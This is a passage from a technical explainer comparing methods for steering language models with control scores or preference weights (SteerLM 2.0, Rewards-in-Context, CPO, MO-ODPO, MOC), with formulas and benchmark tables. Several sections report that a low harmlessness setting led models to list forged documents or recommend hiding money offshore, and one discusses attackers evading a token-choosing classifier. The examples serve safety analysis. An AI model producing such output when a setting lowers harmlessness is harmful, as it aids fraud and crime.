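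Unlike RLHF, scored SFT has no exponential factor that favours better answers within a score level. It keeps less popular kinds of answer available under their own scores, and improves quality only when someone requests a higher score.

### SteerLM 2.0

Training does not reach the ideal, and SteerLM's loss does not measure whether a generated answer has the requested scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) added such a check in *HelpSteer2*. They already had models for both parts of the Bayes formula. An ordinary SFT model gives $P(y \mid x)$, and a reward model gives $P(a \mid x,y)$, the probability that an answer has the requested attributes $a$. Their reward model outputs one number per attribute, so they used a Beta distribution to turn each number into probabilities for the levels 0 to 4.

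The original SteerLM model, $Q'$, generates ten answers for a prompt and a requested set of scores. Each answer $y_i$ receives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)},$$

and the ten weights are then scaled to sum to one. The denominator corrects for answers that $Q'$ generates too often. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, the documentation, has developers store the logarithms of all three probabilities with each answer. Training compares the weights with the shares that the current model gives the same ten answers. It makes an answer more probable if its weight exceeds its share, and less probable otherwise.

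With two answers instead of ten, suppose the reward model gives the first a 0.6 chance of matching the request and the second a 0.1 chance, and the other probabilities are equal. The scaled weights are 0.86 and 0.14. The model starts with shares of 0.5 each, so training raises the first answer's share and lowers the second's with equal force. Ordinary SFT only raises the probability of answers in the data. However, the weights always sum to one, so the least bad answer still gains when all the sampled answers miss the target badly.

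Wang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 70B, drawing on the same human ratings except in the SFT baseline. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
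| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 led on MT-Bench, which contains requests with several parts and follow-up questions. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to decide which version of a model to keep. DPO was best on the truthfulness questions and on Arena Hard, which is mostly coding, and PPO was best on AlpacaEval. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one, and scored SFT did about as well as the alternatives.

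The sampling and evaluation for SteerLM 2.0 both used a single setting, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. The answers were good at that setting, but the results don't show whether SteerLM 2.0 achieves its purpose of following a requested setting, such as complexity 0, more closely than SteerLM did.

### Twenty answers in ten thousand

Users will mostly want answers that score high on every attribute, and these may be scarce in the training data. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 prompts with one answer each. On a scale from 1 to 5, 1,000 answers score 5 on helpfulness and 2,000 score 5 on harmlessness, but only 20 score 5 on both. If the two attributes were independent, about 200 answers would score 5 on both.

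In the Bayes formula, dividing by $p(s \mid x)$, however small, makes the 20 answers 100% of the output under "Helpfulness:5, Harmlessness:5". The formula describes a model with unlimited data for every prompt, though. The real model is trained on this combination with only 20 prompts, and has to extrapolate what a 5 and 5 answer would look like for the other 9,980.

The 20 examples may also be unrepresentative. Responses that score 5 for both helpfulness and harmlessness presumably mostly answer easy questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. The model could learn to respond to a prompt with both scores set to 5 by writing one short factual sentence, and do the same for the question about the wasps' nest.

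Scoring errors damage rare labels more than common ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 responses deserve scores of 5 and 5. If the scorer recognises all 20 but also gives 5 and 5 to 1% of the others, it adds about 100 wrong examples, and only one in six examples with that label is genuine. A model that reproduced these examples perfectly would miss the target five times out of six. For a combination with 3,000 genuine examples, the same 1% error adds only 70 wrong ones, and about 98% of the labels remain correct.

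If a combination of scores never occurs, $p(s \mid x)$ is zero and the formula is undefined. The training loss includes no example of it either, so the output depends on how the network generalizes from other scores. Correlated attributes leave many such gaps. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, so the data can contain very few answers that score high on one and low on the other.

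Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues studied this problem for agents that take a series of actions in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). The agent learns from recorded behaviour which actions led to which return, the total reward of a series, and is then asked for a high return. Their formula for the ideal agent is the Bayes reweighting above, with actions in place of answers. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for several returns at once, which corresponds to several target scores.

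Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the requested return if the recorded data contain that return with at least some probability $\alpha$ from every starting point, actions have nearly predictable results, and the request is updated consistently as rewards come in. Language models meet the last two conditions more easily than robots do. For example, Lu and colleagues treat a whole text as one action with one reward, so the request never needs updating and only the score is unpredictable.

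The method can still fail when scores are unpredictable. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, raters give a careful answer the top score 90% of the time and a sloppy answer the top score 10% of the time, but 90% of the training answers are sloppy. Careful answers with top scores make up $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$ of the data, and so do sloppy answers with top scores ($0.9 \times 0.1$). A model prompted for the top score will therefore give sloppy answers half the time, and more data of the same kind won't help. This may be why SteerLM improved when predicted scores replaced the volunteers' scores, since a predictor averages out some of the luck in individual ratings.

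The condition on $\alpha$ concerns rare scores. With limited data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the trained agent's shortfall against the ideal one. For a single action per prompt, their bound reduces to

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\sqrt{2L}}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the average KL divergence between the ideal model and the trained one over all prompts and scores. Count an answer as worth 1 if it scores 5 on both attributes and 0 otherwise, and suppose every prompt has its 0.2% share of such answers. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, $L$ must be below 0.00000002. If 20% of the answers scored 5 on both, 0.0002 would be enough. A combination that is a hundred times rarer requires a ten-thousandth of the error. The bound covers the worst case, and a network can do better by learning about high scores from answers with middling ones. But for a prompt with no 5 and 5 answer at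 all, $\alpha$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

The bound mattered in some of their experiments. In one, a simulated point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties, and the training data came from a random walk that rarely achieved a positive return. The methods that condition on returns never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal. On most standard benchmark datasets, they did worse than dynamic programming, which estimates the value of individual moves and can combine good parts of different records. They were competitive when the recorded behaviour was already good.

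### Rewards-in-Context

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found the same scarcity in real data. When HH-RLHF was scored with a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward model, most answers clustered in the middle and few lay near the Pareto front. The paper's method starts much like SteerLM and then generates more answers near the front.

In the offline stage, a separate reward model for each attribute scores every answer in the dataset. Yang and colleagues rescale each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They round the values to one decimal place and add each to the prompt after a text marker that identifies the reward. The prompt for an unusually harmless but not very helpful answer might include "harmless 1.8, helpful −0.6". The loss is the conditional loss above, with these values as $s(x,y)$.

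In the online stage, Yang and colleagues prompt this model for answers close to the front. They draw 20,000 prompts and set the target to its maximum for every reward except one, which gets a random value. The reward models score the answers, and a filter called multi-objective rejection sampling removes those that fall below the 70th percentile on every reward. The model then trains on the remaining answers, labelled with the rewards they obtained, together with half as many filtered answers from the original dataset. Unlike SteerLM's fourth step, which uses only score combinations already in the corpus, this stage can use new ones.

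Users of Rewards-in-Context choose weights, which a formula converts to target rewards. The obvious conversion is linear, so that a weight of 0.5 requests the middle of the range. Yang and colleagues instead pose an optimisation problem: maximise the weighted sum of the rewards under a limit on how high they can all be together. A parameter $p$ sets the shape of the limit. They mostly used a version based on $p = \infty$, which for $N$ rewards is

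$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N,\\ N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min} & \text{if } w_i < 1/N. \end{cases}$$

Their rescaled rewards run from about −4 to 4. For two attributes, the conversions give these targets:

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Linear | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.4, −2.4 | 3.8, −2.1 | 4.0, −0.8 |
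| 1.0, 0.0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 | 4.0, −4.0 |

Linear conversion did worst in the experiments. This may have been because it requests only an average answer on each attribute when someone cares equally about both, as the top row shows. The other two versions performed almost identically, even though they request very different levels.

With equal weights, the $p = \infty$ version sets a target four standard deviations above average on both attributes. If the rewards were independent and normally distributed, about one answer in a billion would reach it. HH-RLHF has 160,000 prompts, so the model can't have learned this target from examples. The target works to the extent that higher targets produce higher rewards beyond the range of the data, which Yang and colleagues observed with single rewards. A target of 4.0 is therefore more a request for the highest possible reward than for a specific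 level.

As the bottom row shows, all three conversions turn a weight of zero on harmlessness into a request for the least harmless answer in the range, when it ought to mean only that the user doesn't care about harmlessness. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model listed the forged documents to obtain. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice on job applications, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't understand the question. They warn that malicious users could exploit such settings and recommend additional checks and filters. Dong and colleagues suggest that developers let most users change only some attributes.

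The main experiments used Llama 2 7B for two tasks, assistant dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. Yang and colleagues compared the method with multi-objective RLHF, which trains a separate model for each set of weights, and with Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of models trained on one reward each. On 2,000 test prompts per task, the front from Rewards-in-Context lay outside both of the others. The training costs for helpfulness and harmlessness were:

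| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five sets of weights | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, offline stage only | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two online rounds | 153.2 |

Adding a sixth set of weights would take roughly another 295 GPU hours with multi-objective RLHF and none with Rewards-in-Context. The difference in quality is harder to interpret. The same reward models labelled the training data and scored the test, so Rewards-in-Context's advantage might not hold with different ones. The starting points also differed, especially in the summary task. Rewards-in-Context trained the base model directly, while both competing methods began from an SFT model that had become less faithful to the original posts. Yang and colleagues attribute the large gap in the summary task to this loss of faithfulness, which reinforcement learning did not repair.

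### Whether resampling fills the gap

In the earlier example, only 20 answers in the corpus score 5 on both attributes. If the trained model is asked for 5 and 5 on all 10,000 prompts and succeeds just 5% of the time, it produces 500 new examples, 25 times as many, spread over many kinds of question. The 9,500 failures do no harm, because each goes into the training data with the scores it actually received. A second round starts from a better model and should succeed more often.

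The limits described by Brandfonbrener and colleagues apply to a fixed set of recorded behaviour. With a language model, $\alpha$ need not stay fixed, because the model can easily produce new answers and a reward model can score them at once. Quark also defines its tokens by rank, so the top token always covers a fifth of the pool and can't become rare. This protection disappears with several attributes, because the best fifth for helpfulness and the best fifth for harmlessness may have no answers in common.

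Yang and colleagues' ablations support the reply, within limits. Offline training alone produced a considerable front, and the online rounds pushed it outwards. Most of that gain came from generating new answers, and the filter added only a little. The filter's small effect is unsurprising, since an answer passes if it scores well on at least one reward. With two independent rewards and thresholds at the 70th percentile, 51% of answers would pass, including very helpful ones that are also very harmful. In SteerLM, where the new requests stayed within the existing combinations, resampling gained half a point.

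Resampling can add 5 and 5 answers only if the model sometimes produces them, though a round without any may still add enough answers at 4 and 5 to make them more likely in the next. Resampling also relies on the reward model more heavily than the original data did. Answers that the reward model overrates enter the training set with high labels, and in the next round the model is prompted for more answers with those labels. The 1% error rate from the earlier example is likely to grow if the model learns which kinds of answers are overrated.

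The model may be unable to produce some combinations of attributes because the attributes are correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two pairs of positively correlated rewards, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, and got no clear Pareto front from either. They suspect that the model learned the correlation and followed one reward while ignoring the other. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the target would be the maximum on the first reward and a value well below average on the second, but few answers in the data could have had that combination.

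## Preference pairs judged under a stated setting

Scored SFT only makes answers that fit a request more likely, while training on preference pairs also makes worse-fitting answers less likely. In standard DPO, each pair has a single label that applies to every user. But if developers have a score for each answer on each attribute, they can work out which answer a given setting favours and give the same pair opposite labels under different settings.

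In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method, CPO, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They argue that users seldom need the maximum on all three. Someone with a practical problem may care mostly about getting a useful answer, while someone with a controversial question may care more about whether the answer is ethical. Users set targets for the attributes they want to control, and CPO trains the model to meet those targets while doing as well as possible on the other attributes.

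### The two stages

The first stage is scored SFT, much as in SteerLM, with tokens such as "Helpfulness:5" in the prompt. The examples have tokens for one, two or all three attributes, in balanced proportions, so the model learns to handle requests that leave some attributes unspecified.

The second stage is conditional DPO. For each prompt, the developers choose a set of targets $c$ and give every available answer a reward that depends on them:

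$$R = \sum_{i} \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if attribute } i \text{ is controlled},\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's score on attribute $i$ and $c_i$ is the target. The weights $\omega_i$ sum to one and set how much each attribute counts, while $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for missing a target. The reward therefore falls in proportion to a controlled attribute's distance from its target, in either direction, and rises with the score on an uncontrolled attribute.

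The answer with the higher $R$ becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, and the other becomes $y_l$. The loss is the DPO loss with the tokens added to the context:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid c, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid c, x)}\right)\right].$$

The reference model is the first-stage model, so it is already trained to use the tokens. If no attribute is controlled, $R$ is a weighted sum of the scores and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

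### One pair, two labels

Suppose someone asks how long a second-hand car will last. Answer A gives a detailed estimate but presents some guesses as facts, so it scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty. Answer B says only that nobody can tell without inspecting the car, and scores 2 and 5. With equal weights of 0.5 on the two attributes and $\lambda = 1$, the rewards are:

| Token | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
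|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0 | 1.0 + 2.5 = 3.5 | A |
| Helpfulness:5 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | −1.5 + 2.5 = 1.0 | A |
| Helpfulness:2 | −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 | B |
| Honesty:5 | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | A |

Training makes A more probable and B less probable under "Helpfulness:5", and does the reverse under "Helpfulness:2". The labels don't contradict each other because the tokens make the two cases different prompts.

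In the last row, "Honesty:5" surprisingly favours the less honest answer. An answer's distance from the top of the scale is $5 - p$, so at $\lambda = 1$ the penalised attribute contributes its ordinary score minus a constant, which cancels when two answers are compared. Requesting the top level therefore produces the same labels as making no request. "Honesty:5" must get its distinct meaning elsewhere, mainly from the first stage, where it appeared only with answers that scored 5 for honesty.

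If $\lambda$ is below 1, asking for the top level of an attribute gives it less weight than leaving it open. At $\lambda = 0.5$, B wins under "Helpfulness:5" by 1.75 to 1.5, though A wins with no token. Guo and colleagues report using 0.5, which they describe as an even balance between control and maximisation. They may therefore have halved the weight of the uncontrolled attributes too, in which case A wins again. When they varied $\lambda$, larger values gave tighter control, while quality first rose and then fell. They found 0.4 a good compromise.

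The labels also don't record how clearly one answer won, so the narrow win by 1.5 to 1.0 and the wide one by 2.5 to 0 have the same effect on the loss. Because the developers compute the labels from fixed scores, a given pair under a given token always has the same winner. In the earlier 60/40 example, disagreement among labellers kept the fitted reward gap finite. Here the loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so the amount of training largely determines how strongly the model prefers the winner.

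### What the conditional pairs added

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Most of their scored answers came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four models' answers to each prompt for helpfulness and honesty. UltraFeedback contained no safety data, so they built UltraSafety, with 3,000 harmful instructions. Each instruction came with a jailbreak prompt (text designed to get round a model's safety training) and four answers that GPT-4 rated as harmful or harmless. They also used HH-RLHF for harmlessness. The first training stage used 114,000 examples, including 60,000 from a general collection of conversations, and the second used 120,000 preference pairs.

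GPT-4 scored the test answers from 1 to 10. The helpfulness questions came from MT-Bench, and the honesty questions came from HaluEval 2.0, which checks for invented facts in areas such as finance and biomedicine. For harmlessness, Guo and colleagues used 200 jailbreak prompts from HackaPrompt, a collection from a public hacking competition.

In one set of experiments, they controlled one attribute at a time and compared CPO with two simpler versions. One version stopped after the first stage, and the other followed it with ordinary DPO. These are the helpfulness scores at each requested level:

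| Requested helpfulness | First stage only | First stage, then ordinary DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

At level 5, ordinary DPO and CPO perform almost equally, as expected from the formula, because a request for the highest level ranks answers just as ordinary DPO does. They differ at the lower levels. Scored SFT gave the model a range of about 2 points. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 0.4 because it always favours the better answer and so does not train the model to follow requests for lower levels. Conditional pairs widened the range to 5.6 points.

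Moving from level 2 to level 3 raised the score by 3.2 points, but moving from level 4 to level 5 raised it by only 0.05. The honesty score fell from 6.86 when the model was asked for level 2 to 6.32 when it was asked for level 3.

Few people would ask for an unhelpful or dishonest answer, so control at the bottom of these scales has little direct use. Control would be more valuable for an attribute such as verbosity, where users want different levels. Letting users request low harmlessness is risky. UltraSafety has only two levels of harmlessness, and when testers requested the lower one, CPO scored 1.56 on the jailbreak prompts, while the version that stopped after the first stage scored 5.10. Like Yang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues warn of deliberate misuse, and they advise developers to consider carefully whether to give users full access.

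An example from Guo and colleagues suggests that the helpfulness token also controls length. When asked for the opening paragraph of a story about a character who discovers time travel, the model wrote four sentences at level 3 and thirteen at level 5. Guo and colleagues describe the answers at higher levels as more specific and of higher quality, but the model had evidently also learned to associate helpfulness with length.

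### The average of 7.69

Guo and colleagues trained one CPO model for all three attributes and, in their main comparison, tested it against other methods that used the same base model and data. One of these, Curry-DPO, trains on the attributes in separate rounds.

| Method and token | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
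| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO, a different token for each benchmark | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The headline result is 7.69, almost a full point above Curry-DPO. It combines the helpfulness score under "Helpfulness:5", the honesty score under "Honesty:5" and the harmlessness score under "Harmlessness:5". The best single setting, "Honesty:5", only equals Curry-DPO, and the other two average less than ordinary DPO.

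Guo and colleagues defend choosing a different token for each benchmark by arguing that no single token suits every situation. "Helpfulness:5" is a poor setting for a harmful request, and "Harmlessness:5" lowers the model's score by 3 points on ordinary questions. Control tokens are meant to let someone make this choice, so a test with one fixed token would not measure what the method is designed to do.

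Outside a benchmark, a person or a program has to recognise what kind of prompt has come in and choose the token to match. If an automatic classifier did this and its mistakes fell on random prompts, it could give "Helpfulness:5" to 55% of jailbreak attempts before CPO's harmlessness score dropped to that of DPO. There is less room for error on ordinary questions, where giving "Harmlessness:5" to 7% of them would erase CPO's lead in helpfulness over Curry-DPO, and giving it to 37% would lower CPO's helpfulness to the level of DPO. In practice, mistakes wouldn't be random, because attackers look for prompts that the classifier takes for ordinary questions.

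The comparison also gives CPO a choice that the other methods don't have. The single-attribute experiments are more even. With the top-level token for each benchmark, the version with ordinary DPO in its second stage scored 6.83, 8.78 and 7.20, an average of 7.60. CPO averaged 7.79 in the same experiments. Most of the headline gain therefore seems to come from fitting the model's behaviour to each benchmark, and only a small part from conditional pairs.

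Developers could also set all three tokens to 5 and leave the choice to the model. Guo and colleagues give one example, a question about hiding money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty at 5, the model's answer recommended offshore accounts and shell companies. When they added "Harmlessness:5", the answer described this as illegal and suggested lawful ways to protect one's wealth. Most people would want this behaviour by default, but the benchmark comparison doesn't include the setting with all three tokens at 5.

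Human annotators also scored a sample of CPO's answers, giving an average of 7.56. Their scores agreed with GPT-4's by 91% to 98%, depending on the benchmark, which supports GPT-4's scores for CPO. But Guo and colleagues report no human scores for the competing methods, so the evidence for the size of CPO's lead comes only from GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 had also rated much of the training data, although this should have helped the other methods too, which trained on the same data.

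### Conflicting pairs in image models

If conditioning resolves contradictory labels, it should help most when each output in a pair is better on different attributes. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with image generators in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. Their version of conditional DPO labels the preferred image "win", "lose" or "tie" against the other image on each attribute. A user who wants a beautiful image then asks for a "win" on aesthetics.

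They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on pairs whose attributes conflicted and measured how often its images beat those of the original model. Averaged over six automatic measures, standard DPO won 59.0% of the time and the conditional method won 77.0%. Four of the measures had supplied training labels, but the conditional method also led on the other two. The conditional method had additional layers and an SFT stage, which may account for part of the difference.

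Removing the conflicting pairs also works well. Standard DPO averaged 66.7% on a random selection of pairs and 78.7% on conflict-free pairs, while the conditional method averaged 81.1% on the random selection. So most of the benefit can come from not training on contradictory labels, although filtering discards 82% of the data and gives users no control.

### Fresh answers ranked by weights

CPO needs a score on every attribute for every answer. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that such data are often unavailable, because preference datasets usually cover different attributes separately and complete labels are expensive to collect. Their method, MO-ODPO, starts with a set of prompts and one reward model per attribute, and creates its own preference pairs during training. It trains a single model for all preference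 vectors, whereas MODPO, an earlier extension of DPO to several attributes, needs a separate model for each vector.

For each prompt, the method draws a random preference vector, rounds its weights to one decimal place, and writes them in front of the prompt as a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The current model generates two answers to this combined prompt. The reward models score each answer against the original question alone, so the scores don't depend on the requested weights. The method then multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and labels the answer with the higher total as preferred. It updates the model on this pair with DPO before moving to the next prompt.

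Two of the earlier answers about the wasps' nest show how a label can change with the weights. The careful answer scored 4 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reckless one scored 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. The reckless answer wins by 4.4 to 4.0 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, but loses by 2.6 to 4.0 when those weights are swapped. The label changes when the weight on helpfulness passes two thirds.

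The pairs in CPO came from other models, some much stronger than Mistral-7B. MO-ODPO instead uses pairs generated by the model being trained, so they compare answers it might give with its current weights. Gupta and colleagues chose this design because DPO on a fixed dataset tends to overfit quickly. The drawback is that the developers have to generate and score new answers throughout training.

They tested the method on PaLM 2 XS, a small model from Google, with the same kinds of task as Rewards-in-Context, assistant dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. In the summary task, one reward favoured comprehensive summaries. The other checked whether the original post supported the summary, and tended to favour shorter ones. They compared four other methods with similar amounts of computation:

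- Rewarded Soups, here averaging models trained by reinforcement learning
- ODPO Soups, averaging models trained by online DPO
- Rewards-in-Context
- reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt

At settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, MO-ODPO's Pareto front lay outside those of all competitors except ODPO Soups. The results were similar with a smaller version of PaLM 2. ODPO Soups scored highest on each reward, which is unsurprising because each of its component models had trained for only one. Gupta and colleagues judge its trade-offs between rewards worse, since each component model does poorly on the reward it never trained for. A user who cares about only one attribute might still do better with the model trained for it.

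On the summary task, Rewards-in-Context produced a wide range of trade-offs early in training, but further training didn't raise its rewards. After one pass through the data, MO-ODPO had higher rewards but a narrow range of trade-offs, which widened in later passes. Models trained on preference pairs thus seem to learn quality sooner than control, and developers who stop early may conclude that the model doesn't respond to its settings.

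The reward models used in training had also supplied these scores, so Gupta and colleagues had a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 answers at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. To win, an answer had to be better on one attribute and at least as good on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than those of its competitors, with larger differences in dialogue than in summaries.

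A high helpfulness weight did not always make the model comply. Gupta and colleagues also tried the question about a bank teller's job under a false identity with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The model advised against it and listed the risks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning suggested making a fake résumé. Gupta and colleagues see the first answer as a good balance, and they acknowledge that weights can guide a model's answers without guaranteeing them. The first answer is certainly safer, but the second arguably follows the weights more closely if they are taken literally.

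In the automatic judge's comparisons, MO-ODPO differed least from reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt. Both methods train one model on randomly drawn weights and freshly generated answers, so they are much more similar to each other than to parameter averaging. Both also worked best when the distribution of training weights was tuned for each task, a requirement that Lee and colleagues tried to remove.

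## Reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt

MO-ODPO uses the weighted totals of two answers only to determine which answer scored higher. Reinforcement learning uses the totals themselves, so an answer that is much better than expected influences the model more than one that is slightly better.

### One round of training

As in MO-ODPO, each round of training begins by putting a random preference vector in front of a prompt, such as the question about the wasps' nest. The model then generates one answer instead of two, the reward models score it on each attribute, and the weighted sum of the scores is the reward used to update the model.

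The update needs something to compare the scores with, since a 4 may be poor for an easy question and excellent for a hard one. PPO therefore trains the model to predict each attribute's score as well. The advantage $\hat A_i$ is, roughly, the actual score on attribute $i$ minus the predicted one. For the weights $w$, the parameters move in the direction

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i \hat A_i\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, w),$$

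which makes the answer more probable if the bracket is positive and less probable if it is negative. PPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of any token.

Suppose the model predicts scores of 4 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, then produces the referral to a pest controller, which scores 5 and 1. The advantages are +1 and −2. With weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, the weighted total is +0.4, so training makes the referral more probable. With the weights swapped, the total is −1.4, so training makes the referral less probable under those weights.

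The optimum is the reweighting formula for RLHF with the weighted sum in place of the single reward. Take the earlier 100 answers about the wasps' nest as the reference model's output, and let $\beta = 0.1$:

| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Referral | Vague | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 93% | 0.4% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
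| 0.2, 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

When asked for "Harmlessness:4", scored SFT gave the vague answer 77% of the time because that answer was common in the data. Reinforcement learning finds the careful answer even though the reference model rarely writes it. It also doesn't require knowing in advance which scores are attainable. Like MO-ODPO, it needs fresh answers, and the exponential favours overrated answers as strongly as good ones.

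### MOC and the meaning of a weight

He and colleagues call their version Multi-Objective Control (MOC). The prompt holds a marker and a weight for each reward, as described earlier. Unlike the basic loop, MOC also aims to make the rewards resemble the weights.

To motivate their method, MOC, He and colleagues use a small simulation. An agent has 200 steps to fish or gather wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time, so every plan brings in about 100 items. With weights of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, gathering only wood gives a weighted total of 60, while a mix of 60 wood and 40 fish gives 52. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum therefore gathers only wood, and it would do the same for any weight on wood above 0.5. When He and colleagues trained agents on weighted sums, one good did crowd out the other. Their single MOC agent collected mixes close to the requested proportions.

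The two methods read the weights differently. In a weighted sum, weights are rates of exchange, and 0.6 to 0.4 means that two pieces of wood are worth three fish. In MOC, they also describe the desired result. Training maximises

$$c_1\, w^\top J \;-\; c_2 \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar R, w) - \phi\big), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1,$$

where $J$ lists the ordinary RLHF objectives, $\bar R$ is the average reward on each attribute and MSE is the mean squared difference. Differences up to the threshold $\phi = 0.1$ cost nothing.

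Helpfulness, unlike wood or fish, has no natural unit, so He and colleagues rescale each reward by subtracting its running average, dividing by twice its standard deviation and adding 1. An average answer then scores 1, and an answer two standard deviations below average scores 0. Taken literally, equal weights of 0.5 set a target one standard deviation below average on both attributes. An average answer scores 1 on both, which gives an MSE of 0.25 from this target. The resulting penalty pushes both rewards down, while the first term pushes them up.

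As long as the running averages keep up with the model, the rescaled rewards average about 1 across all settings, while two weights average 0.5, so no model can satisfy the constraint at every setting. The penalty may still be useful because it pushes the rewards at different settings apart. Changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 moves each reward's target by 1.6 standard deviations, in opposite directions.

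MOC recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training. Each aim has a gradient, the direction that improves it fastest, and MOC uses the weighted average of the two gradients that has the shortest length. If the gradients are at right angles with lengths 3 and 1, the longer one gets a weight of 0.1 and the shorter one 0.9. Both aims then improve at the same rate, so the one with the larger gradient can't dominate. If no direction improves both aims, the weighted average has length zero.

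Computing full gradients for every attribute would take a lot of compute in a model with 7 billion parameters. He and colleagues instead use the advantages PPO has already calculated, which keeps the compute close to that of training on one reward. They trained Llama 2 7B on a single A6000 graphics card.

### What MOC achieved

The main tests used prompts from HH-RLHF and two pairs of attributes. Besides hypervolume, He and colleagues report Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the settings with the order of the results. Tau is 1 if the results for every pair of settings are in the right order and 0 if right and wrong orders are equally common.

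| Method | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Tau, humor and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2 | 10.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.7 | 9.3 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.8 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.1 | 8.9 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MOC's lead is large with humor and modest with harmlessness. Multi-objective RLHF's hypervolume is somewhat lower because it had only five settings to cover the front, while the others had eleven. Several methods ordered the settings almost perfectly, so MOC's advantage over them is in the rewards it reached. Tau would be 1 even for a model whose rewards rose with the weights but stayed far from them, so it doesn't measure the close match that the penalty is meant to enforce.

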